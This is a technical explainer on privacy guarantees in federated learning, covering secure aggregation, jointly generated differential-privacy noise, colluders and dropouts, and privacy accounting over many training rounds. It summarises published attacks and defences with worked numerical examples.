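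In this design each pair of contributors shares a mask, so a million contributors would need about half a trillion masks. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a later design in which each contributor's work grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of contributors. The later design still assumes that the server colludes with no more than a fixed fraction of them.

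### Hiding inputs and limiting outputs

Bonawitz and colleagues promise that nobody learns anything about a contributor's value "except what is learnable from the aggregate value itself". MPC doesn't limit how much the aggregate reveals. It hides the inputs and computes the exact result, so even a perfect protocol can publish a total that exposes somebody. Differential privacy limits what the result reveals, but it doesn't require hiding the inputs from the curator who adds the noise.

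In common language models, some parameters change only if a particular word occurs in the training text. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that if such a model is trained on keyboard input, the server would learn from the sum that at least one person had typed the word, but not who. If the word is a rare surname, that may be enough to identify the person.

An exact sum has no finite ε in general. In the hospital example, the total is 67 with A and 55 without it, so the probability of seeing 67 is 1 with A and 0 without it. Multiplying 0 by e^ε cannot give 1, so δ would have to be 1, which allows any leak. Adding more contributors does not change this, because the definition has to hold even for an observer who knows everyone else's data.

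*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) uses secure aggregation to hide each institution's contribution, then separately tests whether the released result reveals who the donors were. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) that federated learning does not stop personal information from leaking through the output, and suggests combining it with differential privacy.

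### Other people's updates as noise

In practice, an observer rarely knows everyone else's update. To a server that sees only the sum, the other contributors' updates look somewhat like noise, and many researchers had assumed that this protects people well within a single round. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection it gives in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*.

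In this attack, the server must decide which of two known updates a contributor sent. It does not know the other contributors' updates, but it can simulate typical ones. Between 60 and 90 contributors trained a very small model, with 210 parameters for census data or 7,850 for handwritten digits. On the census data, the server could keep both its false positive and false negative rates at about 0.5%. Even at ε = 7, the sum would have needed a δ above 0.1 to satisfy differential privacy. Going from 60 contributors to 90 improved privacy only slightly.

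Ngo and colleagues explain this by treating the sum of the other updates as a bell curve in many dimensions. The two updates that are easiest to tell apart then lie at least

2√(d/n)

standard deviations from each other, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other contributors. More parameters give the server more places to look for a difference, so a large model needs a correspondingly large crowd.

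For the million people in the running example, the distance is at least 63, so the server would practically never guess wrong. With LoRA's million trainable parameters, the minimum falls to 2, and at that distance the server would guess wrong about 16% of the time. A distance of 2 matches one round of a curator's Gaussian noise with a noise multiplier of 1, if the comparison is between any two clipped updates. For the twenty organisations, the distance is at least 14,500 for the full model and 460 with LoRA.

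The LoRA figure for a million people is a best case for privacy. It assumes that the others' updates are independent and spread evenly in all directions, whereas real updates concentrate in a few. But the server in this test only has to choose between two candidates picked to be distinguishable, which is much easier than working out an unknown update. The test therefore shows that the sum provides no strong formal guarantee, but not that anyone could read the training data from it.

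### Recovering sentences from an average

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, recovered training text from an average of many updates. Their attacker is an ordinary contributor who follows the protocol and uses only the model before and after a round, which every contributor receives. They did not test secure aggregation, but it would not hide anything this attacker needs, since the attacker never sees an individual update.

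They fine-tuned all the parameters of Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B. The private texts were film reviews, medical papers and Enron emails. Earlier attacks tended to fail once the number of tokens in a round approached the model's *hidden dimension*, the number of values the model uses to represent each token, which ranges from 768 to 4,096 here. With up to four times that many tokens, the new attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other contributors' sentences word for word. The earlier attacks they tested recovered no complete sentence.

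The attacker could also usually tell which recovered sentences were genuine. In tests on short film reviews, every sentence the attack accepted as genuine was correct, but with texts of 96 tokens, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. A small attack on 32 sentences took about a minute or less on one graphics processor.

Recovery fell as more text went into the sum. With 512 short reviews, the attack recovered a little over 40%, and the rate was similar whether the sum included more contributors or more reviews from each. In the largest tests, with up to 65,536 tokens, recovery approached zero.

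Shrikanth and colleagues tested defences on 128 reviews from four contributors, of which the attack recovered 100 when no defence was used. Clipping made no difference, which is unsurprising because it doesn't change an update's direction. Adding Gaussian noise cut recovery to zero at every noise level they tried. FedAdam, a different rule for turning the average into a new model, also cut recovery to zero, but they warn that an attack designed for that rule might still succeed.

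The attack works fully only on models whose layers run two main operations side by side instead of one after the other. A reduced version recovered 38 sentences from GPT-2 across all tests, and seven of 32 from the larger Mistral-7B. The attack failed at every noise level tested, so the rounding in secure aggregation might also disrupt it, but Shrikanth and colleagues did not test this.

Noise that defeats one attack may not stop another. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked single contributors' updates rather than sums. When they added a little noise, an older attack recovered almost nothing, but theirs still scored above 70% on a measure of how many words it recovered.

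### How much a large sum helps

*Robbing the Fed* (2021) says people considered aggregation "the main source of security in federated learning". For text reconstruction, this view is partly right. If a million people each contributed one 16-token sentence, the sum would cover 16 million tokens, about 240 times the largest amount that Shrikanth and colleagues tested. No published attack comes close to recovering sentences from a correctly computed sum of that size. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also writes in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* that reconstruction "in most cases may not be possible", though it wants developers to assess each system individually.

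Twenty organisations may be much more exposed. If each used 32 such sentences per round, the sum would cover about 10,000 tokens, well within the range of the experiments. They could use far more text in each round, which would probably defeat this attack. But that judgement is based on known attacks, and until 2026 the limit at the hidden dimension also seemed impossible to pass. Using more text would also protect individual sentences better than facts about an organisation's data as a whole, which may influence its update however many texts it uses.

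Someone can learn that a sample was used in training even when its text does not leak. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a consortium of pharmaceutical companies that used secure aggregation. A dishonest member could still learn that some company had trained on a particular sample, but could not tell which company, provided that all companies joined every round. The consortium also used legal agreements to reduce the remaining risk.

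If the group changes between rounds, a server may trace such facts to individuals. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) does this by comparing the sums of different groups, without interfering with training. Knowing that the group in each round is large is therefore not enough to determine how much the server can learn over a whole training run.

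### A server that chooses the crowd

A large sum also protects people only if it contains updates from many honest contributors. In most systems the server decides who takes part. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, describe a server that surrounds one honest person with fake participants. As in the shuffle model, the server can subtract what the fakes sent, which here leaves the person's own update. The cryptography works correctly, but its assumption about the number of honest contributors is false.

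Google researchers added 189 devices to the real training system for Google's phone keyboard, showing that inserting fake participants is feasible. Verified identities help only if the server's operator cannot register fake participants itself. Checking the list of members is practical for twenty organisations that know one another, but not for a phone owner among a million strangers.

A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation by manipulating the training process, no matter how many people take part, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*.

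Having each contributor add a small share of the noise does not solve the problem of fake contributors, because a lone honest person's share is too small to protect them. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise on their own to protect themselves.

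## Noise made jointly under secure computation

Contributors can combine secure aggregation, which hides their individual updates, with noise that protects the sum. They generate the noise jointly, and the server receives only a total that already contains it. In principle, the result is as accurate as if a trusted curator had added the noise.

In *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, Fu and Wang (2026) describe two ways for the parties to make noise jointly. Each contributor can add a small part of the noise to its own update before secure aggregation. Alternatively, the parties can draw the noise inside the secure computation, so that nobody knows any of it. Fu and Wang cite *Our Data, Ourselves*, a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, as an early source for both methods.

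### Noise shares

The sum of independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. If each of n contributors adds a *noise share* of variance σ²/n to every entry of its update, the noise in each entry of the sum has variance σ².

In the running example, each of the million people adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the average update has a length of 0.03. A curator would need the same total noise, and the local model would need a thousand times more. A server that sees only the sum learns no more than ρ = ½ allows.

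A single share of the noise protects almost nothing. If the secure aggregation failed and the server read one person's report, ρ for that person would be 500,000. An observer who wants to know whether a particular update is in the report only has to look along that update's direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. This is true even though the whole share has a length of about 32 and the update a length of at most 1. One organisation's share is larger, because only twenty organisations divide the noise, and on its own it gives ρ = 10, or an ε of about 37.

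*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) describes a more cautious design. Each contributor adds enough Laplace noise to protect its update on its own, then splits the result between several servers. The local guarantee holds even if all the servers collude, but the sum carries all the noise of the local model, which gives up the main advantage of noise shares.

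### Why the noise comes in whole numbers

Secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo some m, so contributors have to round their updates. If they add Gaussian noise first and round afterwards, the usual privacy proof no longer applies directly, because the sum of the rounded reports is not a function of the unrounded sum. Computers also cannot draw from a continuous distribution. According to Fu and Wang, Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the last few bits of standard floating-point Laplace noise can reveal the data the noise was meant to hide.

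Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, solved both problems by drawing the noise from a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. This *discrete Gaussian* gives each whole number z a probability proportional to e^(−z²/2s²), where s is approximately the standard deviation. Each contributor does the following:

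1. It clips its update and scales it up, so that one unit now stands for a small step of size γ in the original update.
2. It rotates the scaled update with a random rotation that everyone knows.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random, so that the result is right on average. An entry of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise.
4. It adds an independent discrete Gaussian draw to each entry.
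5. It reduces each entry modulo m and passes the result to secure aggregation.

The server receives the sum modulo m, reads values above m/2 as negative numbers, and reverses the rotation and the scaling.

The noisy sum can wrap around the modulus m. With m = 100, the server can represent totals from −50 to 49, so it reads a noisy total of 52 as −48. Wrapping does not weaken privacy, since it only processes a sum that is already private, but it causes an error as large as m. The modulus therefore has to be large enough to make wrapping rare.

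Rotation keeps m manageable. Before rotation, an update's whole length may be in one entry, and a million people might all have it in the same entry. Rotation spreads the length over all d entries without changing it, so a typical entry of a clipped update is about 1/√d in size.

A smaller step γ reduces the error from rounding but takes more bits. Random rounding adds at most γ²/4 of variance to each entry, which can increase the squared length of an update with d entries by about dγ²/4. A longer update means a higher sensitivity, so contributors round again if the rounded update's length exceeds a set limit. For an update of length 1 with a billion entries, keeping the increase in squared length to 1% requires a γ of about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

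With that step size, a typical entry of one rotated update spans about five steps. If a million updates all point the same way, an entry of the sum typically reaches five million steps, compared with 158,000 for the noise. A 26-bit modulus leaves room for about 6.7 standard deviations on either side, so some entry would wrap around in roughly one round in fifty. Each person would upload 3.25 gigabytes per round, or 3.25 megabytes with LoRA's million trainable parameters. Without the rotation, a safe modulus would need 39 bits. For the twenty organisations training with LoRA, 16 bits are enough.

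The sum of two discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, because even totals come out slightly too often. If each share has a standard deviation of half a step, the total of two shares is about 14% more likely to be even than it should be. At one step the excess is 0.01%, and at two steps it is about 10⁻¹⁷. Kairouz and colleagues prove a privacy bound that accounts for the mismatch. In the running example with a million people, each share has a standard deviation of 158 steps, or 5 with LoRA, so the mismatch hardly matters.

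Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, avoid the mismatch by using noise that is the difference between two Poisson variables, which are random counts such as the number of calls arriving in an hour. Sums of such differences have exactly the same form.

In Kairouz and colleagues' experiments, 16 to 18 bits per value were enough to nearly match a curator's accuracy. Their models had one to five million parameters, about the size of a LoRA update for a billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues summarise more than 70 papers on private federated training, and the only models they list for those using secure aggregation are shallow convolutional networks and logistic regression. The arithmetic carries over to larger models, but there is little experimental evidence of how well such models train.

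### Colluders and dropouts

Contributors who collude with the server can reveal their noise to it, and the server can subtract that noise. If 30% of contributors collude, 70% of the noise variance remains to protect everyone else. Since ρ is inversely proportional to the variance, it rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. In the running example, ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 and ε from 6.6 to 8.0.

Dropouts weaken privacy as much as colluders do, because their noise shares never reach the sum. The two losses add up, so if 30% of contributors collude and another 30% drop out, only 40% of the noise variance still protects privacy, and ρ rises by a factor of 2.5. Dropouts do make the model more accurate, because the released sum contains less noise, whereas a colluder's noise stays in the sum and still reduces accuracy.

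The server could add the missing noise itself. That would restore the privacy guarantee against people who see only the finished model, but not against the server, which could subtract the noise it added.

Contributors can instead add extra noise from the start, as in the robust trust-graph method. If at least h honest contributors are sure to take part, each adds noise with variance σ²/h instead of σ²/n. When all n take part, the total variance is n/h times what a curator would add, so the standard deviation is √(n/h) times as large. Planning for the loss of 30% of contributors (h = 0.7n) makes the standard deviation about 20% larger.

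In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, the server can unmask a sum only if it includes at least t contributors. Up to c of them may be colluding, so the guaranteed number of honest shares, h, is t − c. For the two thresholds considered earlier for twenty organisations, h is 14 − 7 = 7 and 18 − 15 = 3. A setting that keeps the cryptography secure against more colluders can therefore require more noise.

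The table shows both options for the twenty organisations in one round at δ = 10⁻⁸. The second and third columns use ordinary shares of σ²/20. The last two use surplus noise that restores ρ = ½, with all twenty taking part.

| Honest shares | ρ without surplus | ε without surplus | Noise length with surplus, LoRA | Noise length with surplus, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 50 | 1,600 |
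| 14 | 0.71 | 8.0 | 60 | 1,900 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 12 | 85 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 10 | 37 | 220 | 7,100 |

In the last row, nineteen organisations collude against the twentieth. They know all the noise except the twentieth's share, so it has to add the full σ² itself. Nobody knows in advance which organisation will be the honest one, so all twenty must do this, and the noise is the same as in the local model. Fu and Wang tested this case by training a classifier on MNIST with 16 parties, only one of them honest, and the model was unusable at every finite ε they tried.

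The correction for colluders is simple but easy to get wrong. *Distributed HDMM*, which uses noise shares and secure aggregation to answer statistical queries, gives a formula that multiplies each share's variance by the largest fraction of contributors who may be corrupt. If that fraction is 30%, each contributor would add 70% less variance than with no correction, when it should add 43% more. According to the accompanying text, the factor scales the noise up, so this is probably a slip in the write-up, but anyone who used the formula as printed would add far too little noise.

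### Drawing the noise inside the computation

Surplus noise is unnecessary if nobody knows any part of the noise. *Secure Multiparty Computation of the Laplace Mechanism* writes this as the function q(d) + h(s). Each party supplies its data and some private random bits. The secure computation calculates the true answer q(d) from all the data d, generates the noise h(s) from all the random bits s, and reveals only their sum.

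The basic building block is a coin, a random bit that no party can see. Each party secretly picks a random bit, and the joint coin shows 1 if an odd number of parties picked 1. If at least one party picks at random and keeps its bit secret, the coin is fair and the others cannot tell its value. To make a coin that shows 1 about 30% of the time, the parties can toss eight fair coins, read them as a number from 0 to 255, and compute whether that number is below 77. They do all of this on secret shares, so the result also stays hidden.

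Fu and Wang build their noise from such coins. They start with a random whole number g whose probability is proportional to e^(−g/t), where t sets the scale. Because g is the sum of its binary digits' values, this probability splits into one factor per digit, so the parties can toss a separate coin for each digit. With t = 10, the ones digit is 1 with probability 0.475, the eights digit with probability 0.31 and the thirty-twos digit with probability 0.04. Two more coins add a sign and correct the probability of zero, which gives a discrete Laplace distribution.

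To get discrete Gaussian noise, the parties draw several of these values as candidates and accept each with a probability chosen so that the accepted values follow that distribution. Stopping at the first accepted candidate would reveal how many tries it took, so the protocol always draws the same number of candidates and secretly selects the first accepted one.

Fu and Wang prove that this works even if all parties but one collude, as long as everyone follows the protocol. With LoRA, the noise length for the twenty organisations then stays at 50 however many of them collude, instead of rising to 220.

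A million people could not run such a computation among themselves, so they would split their updates between a few servers that run it for them. They would then have to trust that at least one server does not collude with the rest. *Distributed HDMM* notes that the company collecting the data usually struggles to find other organisations that verifiably do not collude with it, and one company may end up running all the servers.

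### Noise that misses most of the numbers

Many earlier systems drew noise at a standard size inside the MPC and then multiplied it by a public scale. This works with real numbers but fails on a computer, which stores values only to a fixed precision.

In the masking example, the three hospitals' total is 67 with hospital A and 55 without it. Suppose the system generates noise by drawing a random whole number and multiplying it by 5. If the released total is 72, the noise was 5 with A or 17 without it. Since 17 is not a multiple of 5, A must have taken part. The same problem occurs at finer precision, where the possible noise values are fractions with gaps between them.

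Fu and Wang list six published designs with this flaw and report attacking two of them. One was DP-BREM+, a system for private federated training, which they tested on a digit classifier with 26,010 parameters and a total privacy budget of about ε = 1. The attacker had to decide from a single released round whether one training record had been in a contributor's batch. The attack always succeeded when the scale was at least 2, while the success rate of an attack that ignored the gaps fell to 61% as the noise increased. Larger models would be even easier to attack, because each parameter gives the attacker another chance to rule out the wrong answer.

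Increasing the noise scale makes this flaw worse because it leaves wider gaps. A larger clipping length also raises the scale without changing the stated ε, so choosing the length purely for accuracy could remove the protection.

The attack applies to the designs as published. The code released with DP-BREM+ draws its noise in unprotected software, and the code for Orchard adds a single random bit in place of the noise. Fu and Wang therefore wrote both samplers from the descriptions in the papers.

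Generating the noise with extra precision before scaling it removes the gaps but slows an already slow calculation. It also doesn't remove the errors from approximating the logarithms and cosines that these designs use to shape the noise. The coin-based method draws noise directly at the final precision, so it needs neither scaling nor these functions.

### Running times

With the older method, two parties in Fu and Wang's test took about 61 seconds to jointly draw one Gaussian value over a simulated long-distance connection. At that rate, a million values would take almost two years.

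Two newer methods are much faster. In *Secure Noise Sampling for Differentially Private Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the parties look up noise values in prepared tables at positions that none of them knows. In Fu and Wang's method, the parties toss all the coins at the same time, so far fewer messages have to wait for earlier ones.

Fu and Wang report the average time per value for both methods, in batches of 32,768. The table multiplies those averages by a million, the number of values LoRA needs in one round of the running example. The figures for the lookup tables come from Franzese and colleagues' own measurements, so the hardware may differ.

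| Parties | Coins, local network | Tables, local network | Coins, long distance | Tables, long distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 minutes | 25 hours | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| 4 | 28 minutes | 19 hours | 31 hours | 22 hours |
| 8 | 2.6 hours | 17 hours | 31 hours | 22 hours |
| 16 | 11 hours | 17 hours | 67 hours | 69 hours |

With the coin method, 16 parties would also exchange about 15 terabytes of data. These figures are for one round, and the full model would need a thousand times as much time and data. At that scale, each round would take about 20 days for two servers on a local network and more than seven years for 16 distant parties. The parties can prepare the noise in advance, because it does not depend on the data, and more machines could share the work. But generating a billion values for each of many rounds is still far from practical.

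Noise shares add very little overhead by comparison. Each contributor draws its own noise in ordinary software, and most of the overhead comes from secure aggregation, which is also becoming more efficient. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) assigns the adding to a small committee of contributors. Every other contributor splits its update into secret shares, one for each committee member. Each member adds up the shares it receives and sends only the total to the server, which uses these totals to reconstruct the sum of the updates.

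Mehmood and colleagues report that their protocol is 4.6 times faster than the best previous one for 100,000 phones with 100,000 entries each. Based on a timing model rather than an actual run, they expect it to be 25 times faster for a million contributors with a million entries each, the size of the running example with LoRA. The protocol assumes that the server is honest but curious, and that only a limited fraction of contributors collude or drop out.

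| | Noise shares | Noise drawn inside the MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the noise | Each contributor knows its own share | Nobody, unless all the computing parties collude |
| Effect of colluders | Weaker privacy, or surplus noise | None while one computing party stays honest |
| Cost of making the noise | Very low | Hours or days per million values over long distances |
| Feasible size | Limited mainly by secure aggregation | LoRA with few parties and few rounds |

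For a million people, noise shares are clearly the better choice. Planning for 30% losses raises the noise length from 0.032 to 0.038, too small an increase to justify days of computation. The twenty organisations have more reason to draw the noise inside the MPC, because they may want protection against a coalition of nearly all the others. But this would only reduce their noise length with LoRA to the curator's 50, and that much noise already makes training very difficult. A curator can also correlate its noise between rounds to reduce the total, which is harder when contributors draw fresh shares each time.

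### A guarantee that depends on the cryptography

The definition of differential privacy covers observers with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could break the key exchange behind the masks in secure aggregation, remove the masks and read every contributor's report, so the full record of messages has no useful ε against them. The guarantee therefore has to be *computational*, a version Mironov and colleagues defined in 2009 that covers only observers with limited computing power.

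Let V(D) be everything the observer sees when the dataset is D, and let B be any test that the observer can run in a realistic amount of time. Computational differential privacy requires that, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′,

Pr[B(V(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B(V(D′)) = 1] + δ′.

The allowance δ′ is the usual δ plus a small term for the chance of breaking the cryptography. To find that term, imagine replacing the real messages with fake ones generated from the noisy sum alone. Secure cryptography means that no realistic test can tell the two apart by more than some tiny probability η. The fake messages satisfy ordinary differential privacy, because they only process a private sum. Going from the real messages for D to the fake ones adds at most η. Going back from the fake messages for D′ to the real ones adds at most e^ε·η. Together these give

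δ′ = δ + (1 + e^ε) · η.

With ε = 6.6 and η = 2⁻⁶⁴, the extra term is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, far below the δ of 10⁻⁸. As long as the cryptography is secure, the privacy budget is practically the same as with a curator.

Unlike the guarantee in the local model, this one lasts only as long as the encryption remains unbroken. Someone could record the encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, for example with a quantum computer if the keys came from a traditional key exchange. Each person would then be protected only by their own share of the noise, with a ρ of 500,000.

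Secret sharing does not remove this risk if the shares travel through the server. In *DISAGG*, the server forwards every share in encrypted form, so anyone who broke that encryption could recombine the shares. Mehmood and colleagues nevertheless describe the security of *DISAGG* as information-theoretic, meaning that it would hold against unlimited computing power.

### Checking that contributors follow the rules

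The calculation also assumes that contributors clip their updates and add the right noise. Clipping protects the contributor who does it, because their sensitivity depends only on how far their own update can move the sum. If someone else fails to clip, the model may get worse, but honest contributors keep their privacy. With noise, however, each contributor relies almost entirely on the shares that others add. Someone who adds none weakens privacy as much as a colluder does, so surplus noise can make up for a limited number of such contributors.

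A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a contributor show that a statement about its secret data is true without revealing anything else. *Distributed HDMM* names two systems, ACORN and EIFFeL, that use such proofs to check that each input lies within a reasonable range.

Range checks are much less useful once the input contains noise. For the twenty organisations using LoRA, an honest organisation's noise share is about 220 times as long as the clipping limit, so the check has to accept reports of that length. A malicious organisation could then send an update that long and still pass. With a million people using LoRA, a noise share is only about as long as the clipping limit, so a cheat gains much less.

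A range check also cannot show that noise is random. Zero is a possible draw, so a contributor who always adds zero would pass every time. A stronger proof has to treat the update and the noise separately. The contributor can first commit to a secret random number that it cannot later change. The others then publish another random number, and the contributor derives its noise from the two combined. Finally, it proves that it clipped the update and calculated the noise correctly, without revealing either. The slides *Decentralized Algorithms with Differential Privacy* list research in this direction, including a 2022 verifiable protocol for private averaging and a 2023 method that draws random values and identifies cheats.

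Drawing the noise inside the MPC avoids having to check separate shares, but only if the protocol also withstands parties that break its rules. Fu and Wang's security proof assumes that every party follows the rules. They say the same sampler can run on a stronger protocol with more preparation, though the times in the table are for the weaker one. Clipping must still be checked, either with a proof from each contributor or by computing the length of every update inside the MPC, which takes a secure multiplication for each entry.

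## Adding up the privacy budget over many training rounds

Most of the budgets so far cover a single round. Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and an observer can combine what each round reveals about the same contributor. *Composition* means calculating the total privacy budget across all the rounds.

### A thousand rounds

Under zCDP, the values of ρ from separate rounds add up, even though each round's updates depend on the model that earlier rounds produced. With a noise multiplier of z, a round costs a contributor who takes part ρ = 1/(2z²). A round costs nothing for someone who stays away. Someone who takes part in k rounds therefore has a total of

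ρ = k / (2z²).

Keeping the total privacy budget at ½ requires a noise multiplier of z = √k, where k is the number of rounds a contributor takes part in. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the multiplier must be about 32 for a contributor who takes part every time, but only about 1.7 for one who takes part at most three times.

Adding up ε instead of ρ would greatly overstate the total. With a noise multiplier of 32, one round has an ε of about 0.19 at δ = 10⁻⁸, so adding up ε over 1,000 rounds gives 190, while the true total is at most 6.6. The privacy loss in each round is random, with a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so it is negative almost as often as positive, and the losses largely cancel. Their sum has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1, as in the four-person example.

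A phone can enforce a limit on participation itself by counting the rounds it has joined and declining any beyond the limit, so its owner does not have to trust the server to enforce it.

The limit lowers the noise multiplier but does not make the model more accurate. If a million people each take part in three of the 1,000 rounds, an average round has 3,000 people. The noise in the averaged update has a length of about 18 for the full model, compared with 1 if everyone joins every round with the larger multiplier. With LoRA, the figures are 0.6 and 0.03. Developers accept this because phones are available only some of the time, so a million people cannot all train in every round.

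### A thousand shuffled rounds

The method of accounting matters even more in the shuffle model. For a million people with a local budget of ε₀ = 4, the bound for one shuffled round was ε = 0.23. The usual way to add up such bounds is *advanced composition*, which gives k rounds a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is a small extra failure probability. If everyone takes part in 1,000 rounds and δ′ is 10⁻⁸, the two terms are 44 and 59. The total of about 100 is useless as a guarantee, and δ has also grown to about 10⁻⁵.

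Much of that total comes from loose accounting. Feldman and colleagues show that tracking the Rényi divergence over shuffled rounds, as zCDP does for Gaussian noise, gives tighter bounds. If we approximate the clone counts with a normal distribution, each round adds about 0.00011 to ρ. After a thousand rounds, ρ is 0.11, which gives an ε of about 3 at δ = 10⁻⁸. The same training run, with the same noise, can thus have a published ε of 100 or 3, depending on the accounting method.

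### Sampling works only while the batch is secret

DP-SGD lowers the budget further by drawing each batch at random. Suppose a step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the people in the batch, and the batch is a random fraction q of all contributors. The step then satisfies the definition for everyone with qδ in place of δ and

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

For ε = 1 and q = 0.003, ε′ is about 0.005. Even if a result looks typical of a batch containing a particular person's data, an observer must allow for a 99.7% chance that the person was not in the batch.

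*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) gives the effect of sampling over a whole run. Sampling at rate q multiplies the privacy loss of each step by about q², up to a constant. One factor of q arises because a person's data is absent from most steps, which reduces the loss even if an observer knows which steps used it. The other factor applies only when the observer doesn't know.

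Suppose each of a million people joins each of 1,000 rounds with probability 0.003, and the noise multiplier is 1. If the batches stay secret, a standard Rényi calculation gives a total ε of about 2 at δ = 10⁻⁸. If the observer knows who was in each batch, a person who joined three rounds has ρ = 1.5 and an ε of about 12. About 1,100 people will join ten or more rounds by chance, and their ε is then at least 24.

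A central curator can keep the batches secret, as Google did with VaultGemma by drawing the batches itself and publishing only the final model. An average training sequence appeared in about four of the 100,000 steps. If Google had published both every noisy gradient and the list of sequences in each batch, the bound on privacy loss for such a sequence would have been about 27 instead of 2.

A server that runs secure aggregation knows whose updates are in each sum, because it invites the contributors, relays their keys to one another and records who drops out. Against that server q is effectively 1, so sampling does not lower ε. Sampling may still lower ε against outsiders who see only the models, provided that the server chose contributors at random and keeps its lists secret. The example above would then have an ε of 2 for outsiders and 12 or more for the server. A developer who publishes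 only the smaller number omits the weaker guarantee against the server, which sees more than the outsiders do.

Drawing a random batch of phones is also difficult. In *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins*, Balle, Kairouz and colleagues point out that each phone determines when it contacts the server, and that the server cannot contact a particular phone and may not know how many phones exist. They quote the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, which calls such sampling "nearly impossible in practice".

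Organisations are easier to sample because the server has a list of them, but sampling doesn't help much when there are only twenty. Choosing ten of the twenty at random lowers an ε of 1 only to 0.62, and it doubles the noise in the average update.

### Batches in the proof and batches in the code

Most privacy budgets assume *Poisson sampling*, the independent random draw in the first step of DP-SGD, but many training programs, even those with a central curator, shuffle the dataset and work through it in order. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, cite earlier work showing that shuffling can give substantially weaker privacy than the Poisson calculation suggests. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) describes tight accounting for shuffled batches as an open problem.

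Google trimmed large batches to a fixed size for VaultGemma. With this method, adding a record to a full batch pushes another out. The sum can then move by two clipping lengths instead of one, so the noise is only half as large as it should be. Feldman and colleagues describe a recent analysis by Ganesh that accounts for this doubling only in proportion to the chance that a batch overflows.

In *VaultGemma*, the average batch was nearly nine standard deviations smaller than the maximum, so the probability of even one overflow in the whole run was about one in ten trillion, far below the stated δ. Padding took up less than 2% of each batch, so this margin added little computation. Small batches vary more in size relative to their average, so they need proportionally more padding for the same margin.

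### Contributors who choose their own rounds

If the server cannot draw a random batch, contributors can randomise their own participation. In Balle and colleagues' *random check-ins*, each person takes part with a fixed probability and picks a random time slot. The server uses one person's update from each slot, or a dummy update if the slot is empty.

Suppose a million people each take part with probability 1%, there are 10,000 slots, and each update has a local budget of ε₀ = 1. The theorem then gives an ε of about 0.0017 at δ = 10⁻⁸. On average one person checks in per slot, but about 37% of the slots are empty and contribute only noise.

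That result requires local randomisers with δ = 0. For Gaussian noise, the theorem replaces ε₀ with 8ε₀, and the bound in this example rises above 200, which is much worse than the local guarantee. Balle and colleagues also assume that the server is trustworthy and that no outsider can observe its communication with the phones. Random check-ins therefore solve the availability problem, but they don't hide from the server which phones took part.

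Later designs removed some of these restrictions. In *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022), each available contributor decides afresh in every round whether to join, then trains on a random part of its own data. Each contributor can calculate its own privacy loss without knowing how many others took part, and the proof covers Gaussian noise. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins* (Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi, 2022) adds a trusted shuffler.

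Another option is *random allocation*, in which each contributor picks a fixed number of rounds at random, so nobody can take part in far more rounds than expected. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) compares taking part in exactly four of ten rounds with Poisson sampling at the same average rate. Under Poisson sampling, about 1.2% of contributors would take part in eight or more rounds. That probability is much larger than a tiny δ allows for, so the fixed number gives better privacy.

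Over longer runs, the two schemes offer similar privacy, but neither is always better. When each person is used in an average of three rounds out of 1,000, Poisson sampling leaves about 5% of people out of training, while random allocation uses everyone. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* proves that Poisson sampling is strictly more private for a range of negative ε values. Nobody publishes a negative ε, but accounting methods use these values when they combine procedures, so a developer cannot simply substitute the Poisson figures for random allocation.

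Random allocation also assumes that a phone is available in the rounds randomly assigned to it. A phone that takes part only when it is charging at home does not follow a random schedule.

### Hiding how many people took part

The proofs for Poisson sampling and random allocation also assume that nobody sees the size of the batch. But a server that adds up messages can usually count them. If its operator knows which other people took part, as differential privacy has to assume, a count of 3,001 instead of 3,000 reveals that the one remaining person also took part.

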